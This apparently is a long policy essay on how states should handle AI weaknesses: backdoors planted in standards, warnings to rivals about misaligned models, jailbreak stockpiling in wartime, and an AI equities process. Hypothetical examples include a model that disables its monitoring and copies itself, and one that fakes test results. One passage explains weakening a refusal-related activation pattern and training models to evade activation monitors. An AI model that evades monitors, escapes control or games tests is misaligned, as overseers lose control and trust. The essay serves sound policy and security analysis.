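A state that wanted to keep its backdoors could more easily argue for a weak test. It could support a standard under which developers screen each batch of data separately, even though the state knew that some poisoned data passes such a screen. Nobody could prove bad faith, because the rule would look sensible and most experts might honestly support it.

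The best defence is to require a detailed justification for what a standard contains. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) analysed how an attacker might get a weak elliptic curve adopted, and found that how hard this is depends on the criteria the public uses to accept a curve. For AI, this defence would mean publishing who proposed each requirement and why, and giving reviewers more time than the six and a half weeks NIST allowed for comments on the draft that contained Dual EC.

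### Has a state already done it?

None of the research on backdoors described here documents one that a state planted in an AI model. The researchers made the backdoors themselves to learn what is possible. CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek's insecure code concerns a real product, but the cause may be censorship training rather than sabotage.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no state has planted a weakness in an AI model or standard. NIST staff were asking about Dual_EC_DRBG's Q value in 2004 and experts explained the backdoor in 2007, but strong evidence of intent appeared only in 2013, when an insider leaked it. Juniper's customers ran altered software for three years without noticing. Outsiders would have less to examine in a backdoored model than they had in either of those cases.

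## Would a state tell a rival that its AI is misaligned?

Unlike a backdoor, which serves the state that planted it, misalignment may benefit nobody. Suppose an American agency tests a new Chinese model and finds that it sometimes disables its monitoring software and copies itself to other machines. No public record shows a government privately giving a rival such evidence. The VEP offers little guidance, because this evidence rarely fits the charter's definition of a vulnerability and deciding whether to tell a rival differs from the choice the board makes about software.

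A rival's misaligned AI may also harm the country that found the problem. A flaw in software that only a Chinese ministry uses endangers only that ministry, but a model that escapes its operators' control could break into computers anywhere, including American ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which one state's loss of control threatens the survival of the others. Most misalignment would be much less dramatic. For example, a model that fakes its own test results in a Chinese factory mainly hurts the factory's owner.

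A state that finds a flaw in a rival's AI also can't fix it. When the US government was worried about Anthropic's Fable 5, it could shut off access. It can't do that to a model running in a Chinese data centre, so it can only strengthen its own defences and hope that the developer acts.

Warning a rival may also make it stronger. A military cannot rely on a model that pursues its own aims, so a warning that leads the rival to fix its model gives it a more useful one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also improve performance. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers.

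### Five options

| Option | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The rival can repair the model without embarrassment | It may expose the source and strengthen the rival |
| Publication | Every user hears at once, and outsiders can check the evidence | It embarrasses the rival and may help attackers |
| Telling allies only | Allies can check the finding and protect themselves | The model stays as it is, and a leak becomes more likely |
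| Silence | The source stays safe and the rival keeps an unreliable model | The finder remains exposed if the harm spreads |
| Exploitation | The finder could disrupt the rival's AI when it chooses | It could set off the very harm the finder fears |

A government could warn the developer privately and publish after a deadline, as Project Zero does with software flaws. But nobody knows how long it takes to remove an unintended aim from a model, so a fixed deadline would be hard to justify. A Chinese company might also have to pass the warning to its government under China's 48-hour rule.

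Publication makes most sense for open-weight models. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models are a precedent, though not one that deals with misalignment.

A state that finds misalignment in a rival's AI can exploit it like a backdoor only if it knows what triggers the behaviour. Doing so might be useful against a model that schedules supply trucks, but it would be reckless with one that might copy itself onto other people's computers.

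### When the best choice changes

A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the spread of harm and the closeness of the rivalry. Let *p* be the chance that a warning leads to a repair the model really needed, and *q* the chance that such a model causes serious harm if nobody repairs it. *H* is the part of that harm that would fall on the finder, and *G* is what a stronger rival would cost the finder. *S* is the cost of exposing the source, which the finder pays whether or not the rival acts. A private warning is better than silence when

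*p*(*qH* − *G*) > *S*

Suppose that *q* is 10 percent and *S* is 1, in arbitrary units. The table shows the chance of repair above which a warning is worthwhile, for hypothetical values of the other two variables.

| | Mild rivalry (*G* = 1) | Bitter rivalry (*G* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm spreads (*H* = 30) | 50% | Never worthwhile |
| Much harm spreads (*H* = 100) | 11% | 17% |

If little harm from a misaligned AI would spread to other states, mild competitors might warn each other, but bitter rivals would keep quiet. If much harm would spread, even a bitter rival should send a warning that has a one-in-five chance of working.

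If no harm would reach the finder, silence is always the better choice under this formula, and a hostile government might go further and exploit the problem. This result assumes that *H* includes only the finder's own losses. A government that also cares about the rival's citizens would add their losses to *H*, which could make a warning the better choice.

Officials will seldom know how far the harm would spread. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that *H* is 30 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1,000, the average is 127, and a warning is worthwhile at a 12 percent chance of repair even in the bitter rivalry. The guess that *H* might be 1,000 has changed the answer from never warning to nearly always warning. An official who reasons this way could justify a warning about almost any odd test result, so the quality of the evidence matters a great deal.

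### Is the evidence sound?

The argument for a private warning has four premises: the evidence is sound, the rival would believe the warning, the rival would act on it, and the warning would not expose the source of the evidence. The soundness of the evidence is harder to establish than it looks. A model may disable a monitor because the testers accidentally encouraged it to in their instructions, or because it has identified the scenario as fictional.

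Tests for rare problems also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 percent of models have a dangerous unintended aim, and that a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of harmless models. Only about a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the figure would rise to about 81 percent, provided the two tests do not make the same mistakes. An agency could ask an ally such as UK AISI to run the second test, although that means sharing the secret.

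An episode from 2026 shows the risk of acting on a false finding. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells a CNN report about US special operations analysts who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. An agency that used AI to study a rival's AI could make a similar mistake, and the rival would be less likely to believe its next warning.

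### Would the rival believe it?

The United States warns its adversaries about some dangers. A July 2015 directive requires intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims when they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The victims can be foreigners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) notes.

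The duty to warn has exceptions. According to emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), agencies need not warn drug dealers, or people who are in danger only because they have joined an insurgency. Applying the duty to a misaligned model would be a stretch, since the directive concerns deliberate violence against particular people or places. The directive is useful here mainly because agencies have used it with hostile governments.

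On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The United States had privately warned Iran that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was preparing an attack, according to The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*. It gave the warning even though American officials blamed Iran for a rise in attacks on US personnel by Iran-allied militias, as Bertrand reports in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) says the warning came more than a week before the bombing.

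Iran denied receiving any warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024). The denial doesn't show whether Iranian officials believed the warning. Iran Times (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the warning was specific about the location and came early enough to be useful, and suggests that Iran may have tried to use it.

Russia responded with open hostility to US warnings of a terrorist attack in March 2024. On 6 March the CIA privately warned Russian officials and named the Islamic State branch, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* adds that US officials had identified Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, as a possible target. On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow told Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts,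 for 48 hours. President Putin called the warnings "outright blackmail" on 19 March. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall.

The warning gave the right place but the wrong time, and Russian security chiefs later said it was too general, Kyiv Post reported. The Kremlin then treated Washington's prior knowledge of the plot as "proof" of American involvement, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024). The fact-checking site PolitiFact rejected a similar social media claim because the United States routinely warns even adversaries about such plots.

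These two cases probably make warnings look less effective than they are. After a bombing, officials have a reason to tell reporters that they had warned the victims, but a warning that worked may never become public. On the other hand, China might well be even more suspicious than Iran and Russia were. They were warned about a common enemy, whereas China would be hearing from a country that wants to sell competing models that one of its own prized models was out of control.

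### A test the rival can rerun

The recipient of a warning about a terrorist plot has to trust the sender's informants, but the recipient of a warning about a model can check it if the sender includes a test. The American agency could hand over the scenario, the instructions it gave the model, the software settings, the rule for counting a failure and its own result. If it reported 30 failures in 100 runs and Chinese engineers got 27 on their own machines, they would not have to rely on the agency's word.

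The test could still reveal more than the agency wants. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: the work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival specifically, reveal sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI than on evaluations. Evaluators often use special techniques to bring out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use the same techniques to make its own models more capable.

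For a misalignment warning, this suggests sharing a test of how the model behaves, without expert material on weapons or hacking. The recipient might also fear that a testing program could hide a backdoor, so plain text instructions would be safer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws in them.

The agency sending the test worries that the developer could train the model to pass it without changing the model's underlying aim. The agency could hold back some variants of the test and run them after the supposed repair, but only if it still has access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on evaluation environments that keep the test data private, which might let a rival see the result without seeing every question.

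A successful rerun shows that the behaviour is real, but not where it came from. An inspector often can't tell a planted behaviour from an accidental one, so Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans knew about the problem because they had caused it, much as Moscow concluded about the Crocus City Hall attack.

### Would the rival repair the model?

A rival that believes the warning may still accept the risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead only after scientists put the risk of igniting the atmosphere below three in a million. A government willing to take such a risk would probably not withdraw its best model on a competitor's advice.

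A cold war precedent is more encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

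Misalignment meets the first condition when the harm could spread, but probably not the second. The Americans could explain a lock that worked, whereas developers have no reliable way to fix unintended aims. A warning without a fix might still lead a developer to delay a release, keep the model off the internet or return to an older version. Any of these would put the rival at a disadvantage, at least for a while, which weakens the fear that a warning would mainly help it.

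### Would the warning expose its source?

The directive's duty to warn applies only if an agency can warn without compromising sources and methods, as Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) emphasises. For an open-weight model there may be nothing to protect, because any researcher with a copy could have found the same behaviour. But accurate evidence about a private model suggests that somebody stole the weights, recruited an employee or read the developer's messages.

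The most convincing evidence the Americans could offer is a test that works on the unreleased model, but that test may also prove that they had a copy. If they left out the details, Chinese officials could dismiss the warning as too general, as the Russians did. It would be better to look for the same behaviour in a public model from the same developer and, if it appears there, base the warning on that model.

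As a hypothetical example, if the evidence has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the rival has a 50 percent chance of believing it, and a rival that believes it has a 50 percent chance of making the repair, the chance of success is 20 percent. That meets the threshold for warning the rival in both cases where much harm spreads. But if the harm from exposing the source is 3 instead of 1, those two thresholds rise to 33 and 50 percent, and silence looks better in every case. A government that wants the option of warning a rival therefore has good reason to study models it can obtain openly.

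### Sabotage instead of a warning

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a rival's most dangerous AI projects. A project that aims at overwhelming superiority threatens other states whether it succeeds or its makers lose control of it. Each state would therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and would hold back from pursuing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

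Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of steps that begins with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or weights. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies follow, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. The threat of these actions could also give states leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's project and report only whether it had kept to agreed limits, without revealing its secrets.

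This plan would put pressure on the VEP. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies would take only a zero-day in the iPhone or the workplace messaging program Slack. American AI companies use both, so the board would have to choose between keeping the flaw secret to spy on rivals and disclosing it so that it can be fixed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has no separate step for a private warning, but a state could send one before sabotaging anything. The threat of sabotage might make the rival more likely to act on the warning, but it would also make the warning look like an ultimatum. Putin described even a warning about terrorists as blackmail.

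Covert sabotage would also make honest warnings harder to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps to hide an attack. For the same reason, a developer whose model misbehaves could not easily rule out sabotage. If the United States were known to tamper with training runs, Chinese engineers would have good reason to ask whether it had caused the problem it was reporting. Tampering with training data might also produce misaligned behaviour that the saboteur did not intend.

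*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to hack or sabotage covertly. Deterrence would then depend on threats to bomb data centres, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that even an underground project would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and would take three to five times as long to build. If they are right, sabotage would remain possible and could still create suspicion.

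### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A private warning needs someone to receive it. The US and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks.

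Contacts resumed quickly in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a new dialogue, and the two governments held the first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The talks are meant to address risks including runaway agents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報).

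On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

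The new channel may not cover the warning discussed here. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said each side would alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. China would then have to report that a Chinese model had escaped, but it is not clear that the channel would provide for an American warning that a Chinese model was about to escape. The governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. In September, 虎嗅网 said the main unsettled question was who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that China was wary of letting the United States define this alone.

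The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. But neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

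The two governments may be able to reach a narrower agreement. A Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* considers a sweeping framework unrealistic but favours communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises, partly because one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition of an "AI incident" as a foundation for sharing reports. If the governments wanted to use the channel for warnings about each other's models, they could extend that definition to test results that point to a future incident, and agree in advance what evidence a warning should include. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

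## Would findings about rival models be stockpiled in wartime?

A war would probably close the channel between Washington and Beijing, so each government would have to decide alone what to do with its knowledge of the other's models. No government has published rules for this. The VEP charter has no wartime procedure, so the board would presumably ask its usual questions and reach different answers. Most of what follows is therefore inference from the charter, the measurements described earlier and some hypothetical numbers.

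### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can show how the considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and no agency appears to use it. An agency should disclose a weakness when

(*r* + *q*) × *m* × *L* > *b*

Here *r* is the chance that someone else finds the weakness within a year, and *q* is the chance that it leaks, for instance because a target captures it when it is used. *L* is what the United States and its allies would lose if others used it, and *m* is the share of that loss a fix would prevent. The agency gains *b* by keeping the weakness for a year.

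The left side is the yearly harm from secrecy. It leaves out harm that a fix would not prevent, since that harm would occur either way. Adding *r* and *q* slightly overstates the risk when both are large. If they are 40 and 10 percent and independent, the chance of losing the secret is 46 percent, not 50. The term *b* should include only what disclosure would destroy, so it is small if the agency can get the same result another way.

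Suppose that in peacetime *r* is 12 percent, *q* is 5 percent, *m* is 60 percent, *L* is 100 in arbitrary units and *b* is 6. The left side is 0.17 × 0.6 × 100 = 10.2, so the agency should disclose. When war breaks out, *b* rises to 30, and *m* falls to 40 percent because the vendor is harder to reach. The left side is now 6.8, so the agency should keep the weakness. But if the American military has since adopted the same model and *L* has risen to 500, the left side is 34, and the agency should disclose after all.

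The rule treats the enemy's behavior as fixed. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia instead used two game-theoretic models in which nations choose between protecting themselves and exploiting flaws. Such models can capture how one side's decision to hoard may depend on what it expects the other side to do.

### What war does to each term

Operational value, *b*, would rise most clearly. A way to mislead an enemy drone is worth little in peacetime but could save a convoy in war. Lohn calls it an obvious military benefit to make enemy weapons misidentify their targets or to send autonomous vehicles off course. He also thinks that finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model to resist one. If so, an agency that gives up one weakness can often find another, which limits *b*.

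The effect on *m* depends on where the vendor is. An American company would probably work more closely with the government during a war, and could still fix a hosted model for everyone. Warning a Chinese company would amount to warning the enemy, and the company would be unlikely to help American users, who would have to protect themselves.

The rate of rediscovery could rise or fall in wartime. Enemy researchers would search harder, but more research would become secret, so fewer people would learn of weaknesses from publications. The rate can also jump suddenly. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's defences by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. In February UK AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The comparison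 is rough because these were different companies' models, but an estimate of *r* made in January could have been badly out of date by spring.

Leaks would probably become more likely in wartime because more units would know about each weakness. Each use would also give the enemy a chance to record it, which may be how the hacking group Buckeye got the NSA's tools.

*L* would rise wherever American forces use the same models as the enemy, or models with the same weaknesses. Such overlap is quite likely for general-purpose language models, given the June 2026 instruction to use the most advanced ones widely at national security agencies. *L* could fall for Chinese models if the war led American companies to abandon them.

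The formula has no term for outside scrutiny, but scrutiny affects the numbers that officials put in. In the last example, an official who estimated *r* at 9 percent instead of 12 would get 28 on the left side instead of 34, and the agency would keep the weakness. Nobody could easily show that 9 percent was wrong. Even in peacetime, outsiders see little of how the government assesses AI. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't examine the quality of the government's benchmarks. War would give officials a better reason to refuse outside scrutiny.

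### Three weaknesses and one research result

The table applies the rule to four findings. The numbers are guesses, chosen to roughly reflect the evidence on patching and rediscovery.

| Finding | | *r* + *q* | *m* | *L* | Cost of secrecy | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted US model | Peace | 55% | 50% | 40 | 11 | 2 | Disclose |
| | War | 55% | 50% | 60 | 16.5 | 4 | Disclose |
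| Hijacking flaw in a Chinese open-weight model that US firms use | Peace | 35% | 40% | 50 | 7 | 5 | Disclose |
| | War | 40% | 30% | 50 | 6 | 25 | Keep |
| Blind spot in an enemy targeting classifier | Peace | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.25 | 3 | Keep |
| | War | 50% | 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 50 | Keep |
| Internal mechanism found in several model families | Peace | 45% | 30% | 150 | 20.25 | 8 | Disclose |
| | War | 50% | 30% | 250 | 37.5 | 40 | Keep, narrowly |

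Almost every question in Annex B favours disclosing the jailbreak. Many people use the model, an attacker needs only an account, and enemies are already looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They also argue that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, so reporting one jailbreak may help to stop others. The commercial considerations also favour disclosure, because American developers would resent the government's silence.

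An American agency has little operational reason to keep a jailbreak secret from the model's developer, because it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, as CAISI already does. An agency that wanted to leave the jailbreak open and watch which enemy users try it would still have to involve the developer, which holds the records of what users type.

In peacetime, the defensive considerations for the hijacking flaw narrowly outweigh the operational ones. In war, the same flaw might let the United States take over agents in enemy ministries and companies, and those agents might stay vulnerable for a long time because nobody can recall old copies of the model. Disclosure would then make sense only if *L* exceeded about 208.

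The charter lets the government give protective advice without revealing the flaw, which is an attractive option here. If advice to restrict the agents' permissions prevented 60 percent of the losses, *L* would fall from 50 to 20. But making secrecy less harmful would also make it easier to defend, so the government might keep the flaw secret for longer. Some firms would also ignore advice that came without a reason.

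According to Lohn and Hoffman, flaws stay secret today when no patch is possible, when few people would receive the patch, or when the software already has known flaws that nobody has fixed. A Chinese open-weight model in wartime could meet all three conditions.

When only the enemy uses the classifier, the board has little to discuss about the blind spot, because fixing it would only help the enemy shoot more accurately.

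But other classifiers may have the same weakness. Lohn notes that the techniques behind his altered photograph of Healy Hall can fool many image classifiers at once, even ones the attacker knows nothing about. Making them all label the building a triceratops is harder without copies of the models. A pattern that stops a classifier from recognising a tank is therefore more likely to work on American systems too than one that makes it label the tank a school bus. This inference applies evidence from photographs to battlefields, where light and movement cause further problems.

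With the wartime numbers in the table, the board should disclose a shared blind spot once *L* exceeds 200. Even below that level, secretly warning the American contractor sacrifices very little operational value unless the repair itself reveals the pattern. So *b* should be close to zero when the board decides whether to warn its own side, and under the rule the board should then tell the contractor almost every time.

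### Why an internal mechanism is useful for repair and attack

The last finding in the table comes from interpretability research. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare the numbers for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers, look for a pattern that differs, and then change that pattern. If weakening it makes the model stop refusing, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless requests, the pattern probably helps to control refusal rather than merely accompanying it. If the same experiment works in several model families, the researchers have learned something about how such models tend to develop.

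A developer could use this result to monitor the pattern while the model runs, to check that refusals survive an update, or to train a model whose refusals depend on more than one mechanism. An attacker with the weights could weaken the pattern directly, while one without them could study an open model from a related family and hope the findings carried over. An attacker might also want to strengthen the pattern, since an enemy planning model that refused every request would be useless.

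Repairing a model's behaviour and attacking it both require knowing which internal activity changes that behaviour. Software patches also reveal the flaws they fix, but a flaw is useless against a computer once the owner has installed the patch. A model still needs some way to refuse requests after its developer has strengthened it, so knowing how refusal works may remain useful to an attacker. This is an inference, and a thorough redesign could prove it wrong.

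Secrecy can also protect defenders. Suppose researchers find internal activity that reveals when a model is about to misbehave, like the signal that exposed sleeper agents in controlled tests. An enemy who knew which activity was being monitored could try to train a model that misbehaves without producing it. An agency could therefore keep such a finding secret for defensive reasons, whereas nearly all the arguments for keeping a Windows flaw secret are offensive.

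Annex B fits the finding poorly because the finding has no single vendor and no ready exploit. An agency could also argue that a fact about many models is not a vulnerability in any of them, so the finding might never reach the board.

In the table, disclosure is clearly the better choice in peacetime. Anyone can repeat the experiment on open models, so rediscovery is likely, and a weakness common to several families exposes many American users. The wartime result is nearly a tie. If the rediscovery rate *r* were 44 percent instead of 40, the harm from secrecy would be 40.5, just above *b*, and the agency should disclose. Nobody can estimate *r* that precisely, so the rule can't settle the wartime case.

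### The argument that hoarding would be the default

An official might expect weaknesses to be kept secret in wartime because commanders can name the battles in which a weakness would help, while the harm from not disclosing it would fall on unknown people at an unknown time. The agencies that want to use a weakness also know the most about it and decide whether to submit it for review.

A government can also fail to disclose findings without intending to use them. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to use the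 findings as weapons. Publishing such a study would probably be no easier in wartime.

Secrecy inside the government may be more dangerous than secrecy towards the public. To keep a valuable weakness secret, an agency limits who knows about it, and the people left out may include those who maintain American models with the same weakness. No public evidence shows that this has happened with AI, but it could happen without bad faith, because staff normally learn a secret only when they need it for their work.

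### The argument that hoarding would be limited

Those who expect less hoarding can point out that many AI weaknesses are poorly suited to stockpiling because updates soon remove them. If an agency finds four usable weaknesses a month and each lasts six months, it will never hold more than about 24. If each lasted 6.9 years, the average for the software exploits Ablon and Bogart studied, the stockpile would eventually grow to about 330. Weaknesses would last longer in an enemy classifier that goes years without an update, or in open-weight models whose old copies stay in use.

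Shared weaknesses would also discourage secrecy. In the hijacking competition described earlier, attacks that beat the hardest target worked on each of the other models at least 44 percent of the time. An American general who knew that the enemy's planning model shared a weakness with his own would want his own fixed first, and might worry that the enemy had already found it.

War can also strengthen the case for patching. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced Gold Eagle, he said the administration was bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain" to patch flaws relentlessly, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven ‘Gold Eagle’ Vulnerability Coordination Initiative*. His statement shows that a defence official can present patching as a way to fight, but he meant ordinary software flaws, mostly in American infrastructure, and made no promise about weaknesses in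 enemy models.

Lohn also favors restraint because he thinks the United States is among the countries that stand to gain most from AI, and so has the most to lose if AI is insecure. Even if states ignore a norm against attacking military AI, he sees a benefit in clear rules against attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure. He accepts that adversaries will decide for themselves whether to show restraint.

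A government at war would probably keep most weaknesses that it believes only the enemy has, and often it would be right to. It would have strong reasons to fix weaknesses in its own models, but it could do so only if it knew about them. Much therefore depends on whether anyone tests an attack on American models before stockpiling it.

### What an AI equities process would need

People have asked for parts of such a process for years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked, in a passage on "AI 0-days", whom a finder should notify, how much notice to give before publication, and what counts as patching an AI system. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, wanted federal cybersecurity policy to address AI weaknesses explicitly. More recently, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the VEP itself because of the surge in software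 flaws. The following design borrows from proposals that mostly had other purposes.

#### Members who speak for safety

The board already includes the Commerce Department, so CAISI could take part without a change in membership. But Commerce also promotes American companies, and a separate vote for CAISI would make it harder to sacrifice the technical view to commercial interests. American soldiers who rely on AI also need a representative, perhaps from the Pentagon's testing office. The Defense Department has a seat, but it includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which may want to use the weakness.

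CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA jointly run a standing process for jailbreaks, with monthly meetings with developers. It would judge each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could reproduce it. The last criterion is close to *r* in the rule. The proposal has no rule for what happens if the NSA wants to keep a jailbreak for itself, and it would need one.

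#### A presumption in favour of disclosing shared weaknesses

Before anyone may keep a weakness in a rival model secret, testers should try it on the models that American agencies and infrastructure companies use. CNAS wants the same test for jailbreaks that the government learns of. If the weakness works on any of those models, the agency should have to tell the American developer unless the board decides otherwise.

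Testers would need many attempts before concluding that an attack doesn't work on an American model. If the attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 5 percent of the time would still fail 20 times in a row about 36 percent of the time, but it would fail 60 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time. Testers should also adapt the attack to the American model, since an enemy would.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected company and the relevant parts of government at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the weakness before the finder publishes. In wartime, these notices could regularly supply an offensive agency with unfixed weaknesses in American models. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by choosing CAISI as the only recipient within government, with a written ban on offensive use until the developer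 has finished the repair.

#### Time limits

A yearly review is poorly suited to a model that changes every few months. Permission to keep a weakness secret could expire after 90 days unless the board renews it. The board should also review the permission immediately if a new method makes such weaknesses easier to find, if the weakness is used against an enemy for the first time, or if the United States decides to adopt the affected model. Under the 90-day limit alone, permission granted in late January 2026 would have lasted until late April, but with these additional triggers, the new jailbreaking method would have prompted a review in February.

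#### Planted weaknesses

The charter covers flaws that agencies find or buy, so a new process would have to mention planted ones. An agency should ask the board before it plants anything, because a backdoor may be impossible to remove. Annex B would need a new question about whether someone else could take over the backdoor, as the intruder at Juniper did.

Poisoned data needs particular care because if an agency publishes documents meant for an enemy developer, American developers may collect them too. The agency could not warn the American developers without admitting what it had done, and the documents might stay on the internet long after the war.

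#### A separate path for evidence of misalignment

The rule in this section assumes that harm begins when somebody else learns of a weakness. A misaligned model can cause harm even if nobody discovers the problem, so *r* and *q* are irrelevant. The board would instead have to weigh the incentives to warn a rival, which depend on whether the harm would spread and whether the rival would act.

A small technical panel could first check the evidence and test American models for the same behaviour. The State Department could then recommend whether to warn the rival, with the intelligence agencies advising on the danger to their sources. During a war, the message might have to go through a neutral country. If a model might escape its operators' control, the panel should have to finish its work within days.

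#### Checks from outside

A security-cleared inspector could review past decisions, as IPCO does in Britain. Independent assessors could also check the estimates of *r* and *m* without voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* proposes using such assessors in reviews of new models.

*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a system that would let states shrink their stockpiles without revealing them, by privately comparing what they hold and identifying the exploits that more than one of them has. Those exploits are the least valuable to keep because another state already knows them. AI weaknesses would be harder to compare, because two jailbreaks can exploit the same weakness in completely different words. Enemies would also be unlikely to start such a scheme during a war.

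### Can a secret board bind a government at war?

Critics could object that a secret board can't bind a government at war. The president can change the VEP or make exceptions, and the board's members work for him. If he ordered them to keep every weakness in every foreign model secret, outsiders might not find out for years, and they couldn't challenge the order in court without knowing about it.

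Congress could help somewhat by requiring the president by law to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days of suspending the presumption of disclosure. It already requires notice of some changes in how agencies submit flaws for review. Legislators could then object in private or restrict funds. But the 2019 reporting law has produced only one public appendix, so a new reporting requirement might also achieve little.

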